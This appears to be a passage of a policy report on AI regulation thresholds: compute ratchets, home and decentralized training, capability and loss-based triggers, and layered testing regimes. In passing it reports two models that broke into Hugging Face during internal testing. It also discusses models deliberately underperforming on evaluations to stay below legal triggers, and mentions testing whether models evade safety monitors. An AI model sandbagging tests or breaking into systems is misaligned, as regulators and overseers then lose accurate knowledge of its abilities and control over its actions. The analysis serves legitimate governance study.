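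The falling threshold causes less of the growth in coverage than its critics suggest. Between 2026 and 2030, the gap between the largest training run and the falling threshold grows by 4.3 orders of magnitude. Larger runs account for 2.4 of those and the falling threshold for 1.9. If the threshold stayed at 10^26, the number of covered firms would still grow from five to at least 29.

The choice of g also affects these counts much less than the uncertainty about how many obscure models exist. If the ratchet fell sixfold a year instead of threefold, it would cover 98 models in 2030 instead of 80, before allowing for obscure models, whose number is uncertain by a factor of four. But g still determines whether the models covered are the dangerous ones.

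The weakest assumption is that the largest training runs will keep growing. If they stayed at 10^27, a fixed threshold of 10^26 would still cover only 15 new models and five firms a year in 2030, while the falling threshold would cover 44 models and 24 firms. In that case, the falling threshold would cause all of the growth in coverage.

### What coverage costs a firm

Official estimates of the cost of frontier AI rules are scarce. The best-known European ones are for makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and predate the rules for general-purpose models. They come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, which estimated that a quality-management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. These figures don't include the cost of testing whether a frontier model can be made to help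 with a biological attack, or of securing the model against theft by a foreign intelligence service.

In California, the least expensive duties are reports, though Wharton notes that a developer has only 24 hours to report a critical safety incident if there is imminent danger. A large developer's safety framework must describe how the firm governs these risks, protects its systems and follows recognized standards. Most leading laboratories had published similar documents before the law required them, so the added cost for them is probably small, while a newcomer would have to start from scratch.

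Suppose for illustration that all the duties cost $2 million a year, enough for a few specialists and some outside testing. At $2.95 per H100-hour, that is 10% of the cost of a training run of 10^25 operations, 1% at 10^26, and 0.1% at 10^27. Much of the work is the same for a model of any size, so if the threshold is lowered, the burden relative to training cost is much heavier for the newly covered firms than for those already covered.

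If chips keep improving by 49% a year and rental prices fall to match, a training run at the ratchet's 2030 threshold would cost about $500,000, and compliance would cost four times that. Sacks's objection that a low threshold hurts smaller developers would then be much stronger than it is for a firm training at 10^25 today.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as having the same basic elements of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Since their thresholds are also almost identical, a firm can reuse most of its documents in all three states. The main exception is the yearly outside audit in Illinois.

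### How many firms a regulator can supervise

Governments have so far planned to cover small numbers of models and firms. When the US Department of Commerce proposed its reporting rule in 2024, it expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds for models or computing clusters. Erben and colleagues' target for Europe was the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In the table, a fixed threshold of 10^25 already covers more models than that in 2026, and a fixed threshold of 10^26 covers 24 new models in 2027. Only the frontier-relative threshold stays within that target.

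The number of models a regulator can handle depends on what it does with each one. If two specialists spend three months testing a model and questioning its developer, each model takes half a person-year, and a staff of 20 can examine 40 models a year. By the table's lower figures, the number of models covered by a fixed threshold of 10^26 would exceed that capacity in 2029. Under the ratchet, the regulator would need at least 40 specialists by 2030, and as many as 160 if most of the obscure models count. Few people can do this work, and AI companies usually pay them more than governments do.

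Reading a transparency report might take two days, so even 320 models would need only three full-time staff. A regulator could therefore set a low threshold for reports and examine only the worrying models in detail, as long as the reports contain enough information to identify them. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, treat SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and list which companies to cover among the decisions California still faces in implementing the law. If the purpose is to gather evidence, a few dozen extra reports from smaller developers are worth having. They also find that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, so the state probably can't yet cover many models and examine each one in detail.

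Transformer proposes limiting the number of covered developers by raising the threshold one generation at a time. The regulator would set it between the compute of the current generation and that of the next, test the new models for dangerous abilities, and raise it again if the tests found none. Only a handful of the largest developers would have to comply at any time. Unlike a threshold tied to the largest run, this one would stop rising once a generation turned out to be dangerous. The number of covered firms would then grow as others caught up, and the regulator would need more staff at a time when its work was more urgent.

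## When the threshold reaches universities, small firms and individuals

In the comparison of the five designs, the ratchet stood at 1.2 × 10^24 operations in 2030. If it kept falling, it would soon cover people outside firms. The reporting duty in MIRI's draft treaty would cover them from the start, because it begins at 10^22 operations.

### Who could cross each line

The table uses the same H100 speed and rental price as before, and a ratchet that starts at 10^25.

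| Threshold | Cost at $2.95 per H100-hour | H100s needed to finish in 30 days | Years for the ratchet to get there (g = 3 / g = 6) | Who could cross it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $2 million | 960 | 2.1 / 1.3 | A funded start-up |
| 10^23 | $200,000 | 96 | 4.2 / 2.6 | A university with its own cluster |
| 10^22 | $20,000 | 10 | 6.3 / 3.9 | A small research group |
| 10^21 | $2,000 | 1 | 8.4 / 5.1 | One person |

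For a start-up training a model with 10^24 operations, the illustrative compliance cost of $2 million a year would equal the cost of the training run. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 essay by Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, estimates that most universities have at best a few hundred GPUs, shared among the whole faculty. A university with 300 chips as fast as the H100 could perform 10^23 operations in ten days, but 10^24 would take the whole cluster more than three months.

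A group at Tsinghua University has already passed 10^22 operations with gaming hardware. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 2-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.7 × 10^22 operations. The group used 24 Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming cards, and later 96, and put the cost at under $6,900. That figure spreads the price of their own hardware over five years and leaves out salaries, data preparation and failed runs. The model is nearly as good as Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba released in 2024. Under MIRI's treaty, the group would have had to report the run in advance.

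The last column is probably too cautious, because it assumes today's prices. If chips keep improving by 49% a year and rents fall to match, one person could easily pay for a run of 10^22 operations by the time the threshold falls to that level. The run would then cost about $1,700 at g = 3, or $4,300 at g = 6.

### One gaming card for a year

A person can also train a model at home. A gaming card that sustains 6 × 10^13 useful operations a second would perform about 1.9 × 10^21 operations in a year. It would pass 10^21 in a little over six months and 10^22 in just over five years.

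The assumed speed is modest. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) lists the RTX 4090, the previous top gaming card, at 165 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training. The RTX 5090 is rated at 209.5 trillion. The assumed speed is 36% of the RTX 4090's top speed and 29% of the RTX 5090's.

Measured speeds are about three times higher than the assumed speed. Schultheis and Alistarh trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single RTX 4090 at 4,300 tokens a second, which is 1.8 × 10^14 operations a second by the formula C ≈ 6ND. This exceeds the card's 16-bit maximum because their software does most of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format. Luo and colleagues sustained 2.4 × 10^14 operations a second per card with 24 cards and 1.9 × 10^14 with 96.

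At 2 × 10^14 operations a second, one RTX 5090 performs 6.3 × 10^21 operations in a year. It passes 10^21 in two months and 10^22 in 19 months. A workstation with four RTX 4090s, which cost about $2,000 each, passes 10^22 in five and a half months. The RTX 5090 can also run 4-bit operations at up to 1.7 × 10^15 a second. If developers learned to train mainly in 4-bit and reached 30% of that speed, one card would pass 10^22 in under eight months. The laws count operations equally at any precision, so this change alone would bring more people above the threshold.

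### What such a card can train

A training run can reach the compute threshold without producing a model that anyone should worry about. The first obstacle to producing such a model is memory. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes and an H100 has 80, and training needs room for much more than the model itself. Schultheis and Alistarh largely get around this limit by moving data to the computer's main memory and recalculating some results instead of storing them. They can train a 7-billion-parameter model on a 16-gigabyte card and a 32-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090s.

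Long training times are harder to avoid. The four cards process 3,400 tokens a second with the 32-billion-parameter model. At that speed, training it on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, would take six years.

Training finishes sooner with more cards, but the cards have to exchange results constantly, and gaming cards do this poorly. Nvidia disables direct transfers between them, so Luo and colleagues altered the driver software. They also linked their servers with a 400-gigabit-per-second network. A typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits per second, more than 6,000 times slower.

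The largest doubt about the falling threshold is its assumption that a run of 10^22 operations in 2033 will be equivalent to one of 10^25 today, since many efficiency gains appear mainly at large scale. If the efficiency of small runs improves only 1.5-fold a year, then after 6.3 years a run of 10^22 operations will achieve what takes 1.3 × 10^23 now. The threshold would then be nearly 80 times lower than it needed to be.

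Small runs still improve. Luo and colleagues estimate that changing the order of the training data and averaging several saved versions of the model made their training 2.4 times as cost-efficient. But one such gain is far smaller than the thousandfold improvement the ratchet assumes.

### Training over the internet

People who can't afford a cluster can pool their machines. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains the main techniques. In one, each participant trains a full copy of the model for many steps before syncing with the others, which cuts communication up to 500-fold with a small loss of quality. In another, each participant holds only a few layers, so a home graphics card can help train a model far too big for its memory.

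| Run | Date | Training compute | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s from approved participants |
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 1.6 × 10^21 | Over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs |
| Covenant-72B | Published March 2026 | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 17 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 3.1 × 10^22 | The organiser's machines and 330 from contributors |
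| Orion-100B | June 2026 | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 A100s in five data centres |

The largest of these is Covenant-72B. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) report results broadly comparable to those of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023. Anyone could join without approval, but each participant needed eight B200s, which are data-centre chips. *Orion-100B*, by Cruz, puts the cost of eight at about $50 an hour and concludes that "almost no one can join". Cruz is promoting a rival system that needs only one chip per participant, though so far it has trained its 100-billion-parameter model on only 1.1 billion tokens, as a test.

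Runs that relied on home hardware were much smaller. The company Pluralis trained Node0-7.5B on more than 1,700 consumer-grade cards, according to Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* puts the training text at 36.6 billion tokens. One RTX 4090 could process that much in 14 weeks at the speed Schultheis and Alistarh measured for a model of nearly the same size. The run was partly a test of the system, and many of the cards took part only briefly, but the comparison shows how much computing power is lost to slow connections and machines that drop out.

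Pluralis-8B was more efficient. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report that it processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster with the same nominal computing power. But Pluralis itself was supplying 92% of that power, according to a dashboard it published during the run. If that split was typical of the whole run, the volunteers' machines did roughly 2.5 × 10^21 operations, about as many as one RTX 5090 can do in five months.

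The same dashboard showed machines averaging 20.5% of their top speed, or 4.3 × 10^13 operations a second for an RTX 5090. The original assumption of 6 × 10^13 is therefore too low for a single card at home but slightly too high for one in a pool. At the pooled speed, 10^24 operations in 100 days would take about 2,700 cards running continuously.

Epoch AI found that the computation used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but was still about 1,000 times smaller. It doubts that these runs will catch up this decade. The amount of hardware people will contribute is more likely to limit them than the technology is. Folding@home, the largest volunteer project so far, simulates proteins. At its peak, it could have performed 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, twice the European threshold, but protein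 simulations need far less communication between computers than training does.

For now, pooled home hardware is unlikely to reach a threshold of 10^24. Covenant-72B, which was trained on pooled data-centre hardware, came within about a factor of two. Home machines may be better suited to reinforcement learning. According to Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*, generating the model's attempts often takes more than 90% of the training time, and ordinary Macs can do that part while a data-centre chip updates the model.

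### From company reports to private machines

As the threshold falls, the regulator needs different sources of information. At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a few dozen firms report their own training compute. These firms are easy to find, employ lawyers and have reputations to protect.

At a threshold of around 10^24 or 10^23 FLOP, the regulator no longer knows who the developers are and has to ask the companies that rent out chips. Ansari rates this kind of reporting as possible today, because providers already record chip-hours, power use and network traffic for billing. A provider could add up each customer's chip-hours and send a warning when the total reaches some fraction of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data. Software can recognise AI training from such records with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their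 work.

However, each provider sees only its own customers. Ball warned in 2024 that a threshold for identity checks gives anyone who wants to avoid them "precise instructions" to split the run among enough data centres. Covenant-72B shows how splitting a run can hide it, although its organisers weren't trying to. At least 70 participants did 4.8 × 10^23 operations between them, an average of under 7 × 10^21 each. A provider looking for customers above 10^23 might have noticed none of them. Lowering the providers' threshold to 10^21 would catch most participants, but also everyone who rents a single H100 for a month, for any purpose.

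Below 10^22, much of the hardware is in homes and university departments, where no provider keeps records. There are several ways to supervise it, and none looks practical:

- Electricity use reveals a large cluster, but an RTX 5090 running all day uses about 14 kilowatt-hours, roughly as much as a small heater.
- A register of card owners would show who could train a model but not who had done so, and gaming cards are in millions of homes.
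- Chips could count their own operations and stop at a licensed limit. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop this and another four years to deploy it widely. By then, a ratchet at g = 3 would be close to 10^22, and older cards would still have no meter.
- Inspectors could examine private computers, which in most democracies would require a warrant and some reason for suspicion.

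Very few people would train a model above 10^22 operations, so the number with legal duties might stay small. But to find them, the state would have to monitor everyone able to train such a model.

### Whether the danger justifies it

Ball fears that, as in the war on drugs, governments could push AI development out of sight and end up with less control over it. Supervision would also concentrate power. If only licensed organisations could train models above 10^22 operations, the state would decide who may study how training works, and the licensed firms would face fewer competitors and fewer outsiders able to check their claims. Luo and colleagues point out that studying a finished model is not enough to answer some questions, such as how the order of the training data affects a model's later behaviour, which require running the whole training process. A duty to report would do much less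 harm, but it would still create a list of researchers that a later government could use for stricter control.

People who think advanced AI could kill everyone reply that these burdens are small by comparison. Yudkowsky thinks a limit that exempts small developers only delays the catastrophe until those developers can cause it. A milder version of the argument is that if a $20,000 training run could produce a model that helps a novice start a pandemic, it would be odd to leave the run unregulated because the developer was poor. Governments already license laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens, and few people object.

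That reply is sound if such runs are dangerous, but the amount of compute they use can't establish that. Pathogen laboratories are few and handle material known to be harmful, whereas almost every run of 10^22 operations would be harmless. The doubts about small-scale gains also make it less likely that the harmful runs would produce models as capable as the formula implies.

Someone who wants a dangerous model can also download one, which is easier than training it. Epoch AI finds that a gaming card costing under $2,500 can run downloadable models that match the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier, at least on benchmarks. Supervising home training would not affect those downloads, so while they remain available, inspecting private machines would be very intrusive and add little safety. Rules for the firms that release such models would improve safety more.

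A ban on dangerous training that exempts small developers can last only for a limited time. In backslashN's thread, the user 2001zhaozhao argues this about Plan A, a proposal that relied on monitoring every cluster big enough to matter. Secret projects are easier than Plan A assumed, the user concludes, so a pause can't last as long. People who would not lower the threshold below a certain floor can accept this and treat the limit as a way to gain a few years for building defences.

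### Floors and exemptions

The simplest way to keep a falling threshold from reaching ever smaller developers is to set a floor, in FLOP, below which it cannot drop. A floor of 10^24 would exempt every training run conducted over the internet to date and nearly all university work, while a floor of 10^23 would cover Covenant-72B but not Pluralis-8B. Once the falling threshold reaches the floor, it becomes a fixed threshold again. At g = 3, lowering the floor tenfold keeps models with a given ability covered for about two more years.

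A floor could instead depend on hardware. MIRI's proposed treaty would monitor only clusters with more capacity than 16 H100s, or about 76 RTX 5090s based on peak 16-bit speed. That would exempt anyone training at home and the Tsinghua group's first 24 cards, but not the 96 it used later. It would also exempt pooled runs in which no single site is large.

Pooled runs need a separate rule, because otherwise a person who lends one card might count as a developer. The duty could fall on the organiser. In the Pluralis system, a central service admits machines, checks their software and can bar them, so the company can easily report the run's total compute. A run with an anonymous organiser, or none, would escape this rule. Avraham and colleagues also designed the system so that no participant ever holds the complete model, which would complicate any duty to test or secure it.

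Exemptions by type of developer are easier to write. The EU AI Act does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research. An exemption like this protects universities that keep their models private. But researchers often publish their models, as the Tsinghua group did, and a published model can be misused whoever trained it. The law could end the exemption on publication, but it would still not cover someone who trains a model privately in order to misuse it. A revenue condition would exempt individuals and most small firms, but also any volunteer network that earns nothing, however large its training runs become.

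A legislature could also keep the general threshold high and set a low one only for models that are risky at small sizes, as Executive Order 14110 did with 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. This limits the added supervision to a small field whose laboratories are mostly known already. The low threshold misses general models that learn the same biology from ordinary text, and a developer could avoid it by adding enough other data that the model was no longer trained mainly on biological sequences.

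## Triggers based on what a model can do

Floors and exemptions use compute, or the type of developer, as a proxy for how dangerous a model is. A capability-based trigger would use measurements of the model itself. Governor Newsom raised this option in 2024, when he asked whether regulators should "evaluate the system's actual risks" (quoted in Transformer) whatever the model cost to train. The trigger could be based on a specific dangerous ability, general capability across many tests, or pretraining loss.

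### Tests for specific dangerous abilities

The most direct trigger takes effect when a model has a specific ability that legislators fear. Someone must first define the ability and the level that matters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, gives the example of helping people with a basic technical background create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. Testers then design a task that stands in for the real one. In one of the Forum's examples, novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. If the model raises their success rate by more than the law allows, its developer takes on the extra duties.

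A small trial can measure a model's effect only roughly. Suppose 40 novices work without the model and 10% succeed, while 30% of another 40 succeed with it. The difference is 20 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 37. If the law set the level at 15 points, the trial could not establish with confidence whether the model had reached it. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 460 people in each group.

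These tests also cover only the abilities that someone thought to test. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* predicts that more capable models will have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen in existing ones.

### A general capability index

Lawmakers who used a general index, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, would not have to predict which ability will be dangerous. A law could set a threshold score, say 155, and name an organization to calculate the scores. The extra duties would apply to any model that scored 155 or higher.

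Scores on the index are estimates. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so the model could be on either side of a line at 155. The law would have to specify whether the central estimate or one end of the interval counts. The interval is almost 7 points wide, about half a year of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change of method that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. A new method can also shift existing scores, so a law that relied on the index would have to specify a version of it or let a private research group change which models the law covers.

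A single score also hides differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A threshold of 165 would cover Astra but not Fable, even though Fable scores higher on software engineering (167 to 164), which is probably more useful than mathematics for breaking into computers. Setting a threshold for each skill would help, though legislators would again have to predict which skills matter.

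Finally, everyone would have to use the same index. According to third-party notes on Epoch AI, Anthropic built an internal version from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Scores from that version are not directly comparable with the public ones.

### Pretraining loss

The formula for pretraining loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p)

Here N is the number of tokens in a text outside the training data, p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and Σ means adding up the logarithms for all the tokens. Perplexity is e^L. GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 is a perplexity of about 2.5, so its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice between two or three equally likely tokens. Better models have lower loss, so a legal trigger would take effect when the loss fell below a set number.

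Loss reflects better pretraining methods as well as larger training runs, so a regulator would not need to estimate g for pretraining. A developer can measure loss as soon as pretraining ends, without human participants. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) finds that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

The choice of text matters. Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI used code. A model's loss on code is weak evidence of its knowledge of biology.

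### Pachocki's common limits and Kaplan's reply

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies use perplexity as a shared metric for safety standards. He argued that the various methods for building AI mostly draw on the intelligence gained by training a better text predictor, so progress on prediction is the main thing to track.

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, the forum user Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the central passage. Developers would commit to limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross the first one until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70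 but does not know what they will be. At the rate METR found for most of 2026, a developer's loss would fall through that range in less than seven weeks, so the companies would have to agree on the milestone well in advance.

Pachocki proposed a voluntary ceiling on training, but a legislature could use the same number to trigger duties. The objections to his proposal therefore matter for both uses of the number.

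Kaplan called the data valuable and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. oaoage summarizes them:

- Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning.
- A developer can change the figure by changing how it arranges the training or formats the evaluation.
- A limit on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

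Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the cases behind the first objection, with scores from Anthropic's version of the index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. As in the earlier table of OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

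If a point on Anthropic's scale is worth about the same as one on Epoch AI's, the gap between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet equals almost nine months of frontier progress, and the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 equals about ten. Most of the benchmarks are internal, so outsiders can't check the scores. The o3 model also uses more computation per answer. But the gaps are large enough that modest errors would not eliminate them.

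Faisal quotes Kaplan's description of loss as "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A loss trigger would therefore seldom cover a weak model, but it would miss strong ones. Mowshowitz pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, so a trigger set just below GPT-4's loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between the two.

These examples show that a limit on loss alone would not work, but Pachocki did not propose one. He wrote of perplexity "and other measurements", and he listed progress outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his idea. The two disagree more about how much weight to give loss than about what it can measure. According to Faisal, Kaplan's alternative combines a capability score such as Epoch AI's, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors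 working inside the laboratories would check the figures.

Loss per token is also hard to compare between laboratories. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 800 on the same passage. If one developer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64. The second figure is below the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this. The companies would also need a common text, because each now measures loss on its own code.

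The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, assessed a simple version of the proposal two days before Kaplan replied. In this version, no company would train a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, concluded that this limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI development. They think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset, and they worry more about cheating, unused progress and post-training.

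One example of cheating is a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss is infinite and no loss threshold would catch it, even though it may be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but they would have more trouble with an unusual way of splitting text into tokens, or with training for something other than predicting the next token, where it may be unclear whether the company is cheating. Auditors might have to read the training code and data, then train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

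Unused progress builds up because researchers keep finding better methods while the limit stops their company from using them in a new model. If the company later breaks the limit, or the industry relaxes it, capabilities could jump. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict algorithmic progress too. Unlike a ceiling, a trigger that only imposes duties doesn't cause this buildup, because it lets training continue.

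Post-training is a problem for both. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into an AI better than humans at AI research. Such an AI could probably build even more capable ones despite the limit. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because an incomplete standard could be extended later.

### Testing models in practice

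A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts but can't test the model until it exists. Duties that depend on a test result therefore come too late to protect the model from theft during training, and may come too late to contain it. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in internal testing, and Constantin reports that OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation.

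Developers can partly solve this by testing saved versions of a model during training, or by forecasting its capabilities. Kaplan notes that loss helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. It is less useful for predicting what reinforcement learning will add, as the three Sonnet models show. A law could apply as soon as a developer expects its model to reach the capability level, but a low forecast would delay the duties.

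Results also depend on how much effort testers put into getting the best performance from a model. A model usually does better with well-designed instructions, suitable tools and more time to reason. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives separate forecasts for agents with little and with much of this support. A developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to make little effort, so the law would need to set a minimum level of effort or have someone else do the testing.

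The model may also underperform on purpose if it recognizes that it is being tested and its training has given it a reason to avoid restrictions. Pachocki expects upcoming models to become more aware of when they are in evaluation or training, and expects the main methods of checking their alignment to work less well. Greater awareness does not establish that models would deliberately fail a legal test. But doing so could keep a model below a trigger based on test results, whereas it could not change how much compute the developer used.

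Benchmarks also saturate, as models' scores approach the highest achievable. The newsletter Understanding AI shows this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. A trigger at 85% would have identified one of the best models in 2023 but would now cover many ordinary ones, and raising it would not separate out the strongest models.

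Testing what models can do costs more as they improve, because the tests need longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure how long a task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. To find out how long 50 tasks of that length take people, a tester might pay three people $100 an hour to attempt each one, which would cost about $400,000. At that rate of improvement, the tasks would have to be about ten times as long a year later, and the same exercise would cost about $4 million.

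The law must also specify who has to test. If it requires testing only for dangerous models, a developer that has not tested its model can say it doesn't know whether the law applies. If it requires testing for every model, Transformer's objection about thousands of needless evaluations applies.

### A fixed level of ability acts as a ratchet

Suppose that someone solves all these problems and the test is perfect. A law covers every model at least as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations to train with 2026 methods. After t years, a developer using the best available methods can reach that level with

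C(t) = 10^26 / g^t

This is the formula for a ratcheting threshold, except that g is the true rate of progress instead of a regulator's estimate. Regulators don't have to estimate g because each test result already includes the effect of better methods. A capability trigger therefore avoids the 32-fold error that a compute ratchet could build up in five years.

Coverage still grows because the ability gets cheaper to reach. If chips also keep improving by 49% a year and prices fall to match, an ability that costs $205 million to reach today will cost about $115,000 after five years at g = 3, or $3,600 at g = 6. The law would then cover university groups, small firms and eventually individuals, just as a falling compute threshold would. If g were 3, a capability trigger would cover roughly as many models and firms in 2030 as the ratchet in the comparison of the five designs.

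A capability trigger removes the need to measure efficiency, but it still covers more models over time. Even if capabilities were measured perfectly, the trigger would act like a compute threshold that fell exactly in step with efficiency gains.

A capability trigger would still be a more accurate way to select which models to regulate. Unlike a compute ratchet, it does not cover a developer that uses old methods and gets a weak model. It also covers a distilled model whose training took little compute, and a model that gained most of its ability from reinforcement learning. If small training runs improve more slowly than large ones, as the research on scale dependence suggests, the test results will reflect that too, and the trigger would cover individual developers later than the formula predicts.

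Coverage could grow faster than under a ratchet in one respect. A ratchet can apply the threshold that was in force when training began, but a finished model can become more capable as users find better tools for it or run it for longer. Suppose the test allows a fixed budget of $100 per question. With chips improving by 49% a year, the same money buys more reasoning each year. By Ord's rule of thumb, each year's gain is equivalent to using about 1.3 times as much training compute. A model just below the level could therefore cross it a year after release, even though its parameters had not changed. Unless the law required regular retesting, some old models would become capable enough to need the rules without being covered by them.

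### Raising the level

The regulator could raise the required score each year so that fewer developers reach it.

The scores give a rough idea of how fast the level would have to rise. The best scores on Epoch AI's index have been rising by about 14 points a year, and the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If g is 3, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and efficiency accounts for about 41% of that growth on a logarithmic scale, or 5.7 of the 14 points. If g is 6, efficiency accounts for 53%, or 7.4 points. These figures are approximate because some of the 14 points come from longer reasoning at the time of use.

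| Yearly rise in the required score | Compute rule it resembles | How coverage changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | A ratchet with the correct g | Grows with larger runs and with better methods |
| 6 to 7 points | A static threshold | Grows only with larger runs |
| 14 points | A threshold tied to the frontier | Stays about the same |

Raising the level therefore limits coverage, but it has the same drawback as raising a compute threshold, which is that a dangerous ability is no longer covered once it spreads. The regulator knows more precisely what it is exempting, but still has to choose between supervising more developers and leaving a dangerous ability unregulated.

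### Counting only unmitigated risk

A better reply is that the law should depend on unaddressed risk, not just ability. If software companies can fix flaws faster than attackers find them, or if suppliers of synthetic DNA reliably refuse dangerous orders, a model that could once have caused a disaster may no longer need special rules. The trigger level would then rise for a good reason. In the earlier notation, better methods would not have to increase coverage as long as h ≥ g.

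This is right in principle, and only this version of the trigger could fully escape the ratchet. Whether it would depends on the defenses, which a better test of the model does not strengthen. Defenses against biological threats improve much more slowly than costs fall, so for those threats the level could rise only slowly and coverage would still grow.

The result also depends on which safeguards count as mitigation. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but if it publishes the parameters, anyone can train the refusals away. The developer also has to test the safeguards to show that they are good enough, which is much of the work the exemption was supposed to spare small developers.

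Regulators could also compare a new model with those already available. If anyone can download a model that gives the same help with a pathogen, another one adds little risk. This is a fair reason not to burden the second developer. But a regulator that applies this reasoning consistently would end the duties once a dangerous ability has spread, because the first release has already created the risk.

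Someone who favors the fixed level can reply that coverage should grow, because every model above the level has an ability that the legislature considered dangerous, and the number of such models is growing. This makes a capability trigger easier to defend than a compute ratchet, whose coverage may grow partly because the estimate of g is wrong. But the regulator would still need more staff and a way to find models in people's homes.

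### Layered designs

Most of the practical difficulties are less serious if a rule uses compute and capability for different purposes. In a layered design, training compute or the size of the firm determines who must test, and the test results determine which other duties apply. Heim and Koessler propose using training compute as a first filter in this way.

Testing can be done in stages. In the earlier comparison, a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations could cover 190 new models in 2028. If a standard set of benchmarks costs $20,000 per model and a full investigation, with human trials, costs $2 million, investigating all 190 models would cost $380 million. Running the benchmarks on all of them and fully investigating only the 20 with the most worrying results would cost about $44 million.

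The EU's rules come closest to this arrangement, because they combine a presumption, a way to rebut it and a power of designation. The American state laws have a clear first layer but leave the second mostly to the companies, because none of the main duties depends on a particular test result. The Frontier Model Forum explains that the companies' frameworks name the abilities that would be intolerable without safeguards and connect test results to decisions about development and release.

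Singer and colleagues describe California's approach as trusting companies to design these practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. That makes sense while nobody knows which tests will work. But a company can choose an easy test or a high capability threshold, and a competitor may choose differently. Once some tests have proved reliable, the state could specify them, along with a minimum testing effort and the duties that follow from each result.

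The first layer can also be broader than a rule that imposes heavy duties. California applies its heavier duties only to developers that meet both its compute and revenue conditions. A duty to run inexpensive tests could apply to developers that meet either of two conditions, such as using 10^25 operations to train a model or spending $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending condition would cover a large laboratory's smaller models, and the compute condition would cover a smaller firm that trains one very large model. Some harmless models would need testing, but that costs far less than applying the full rules to them.

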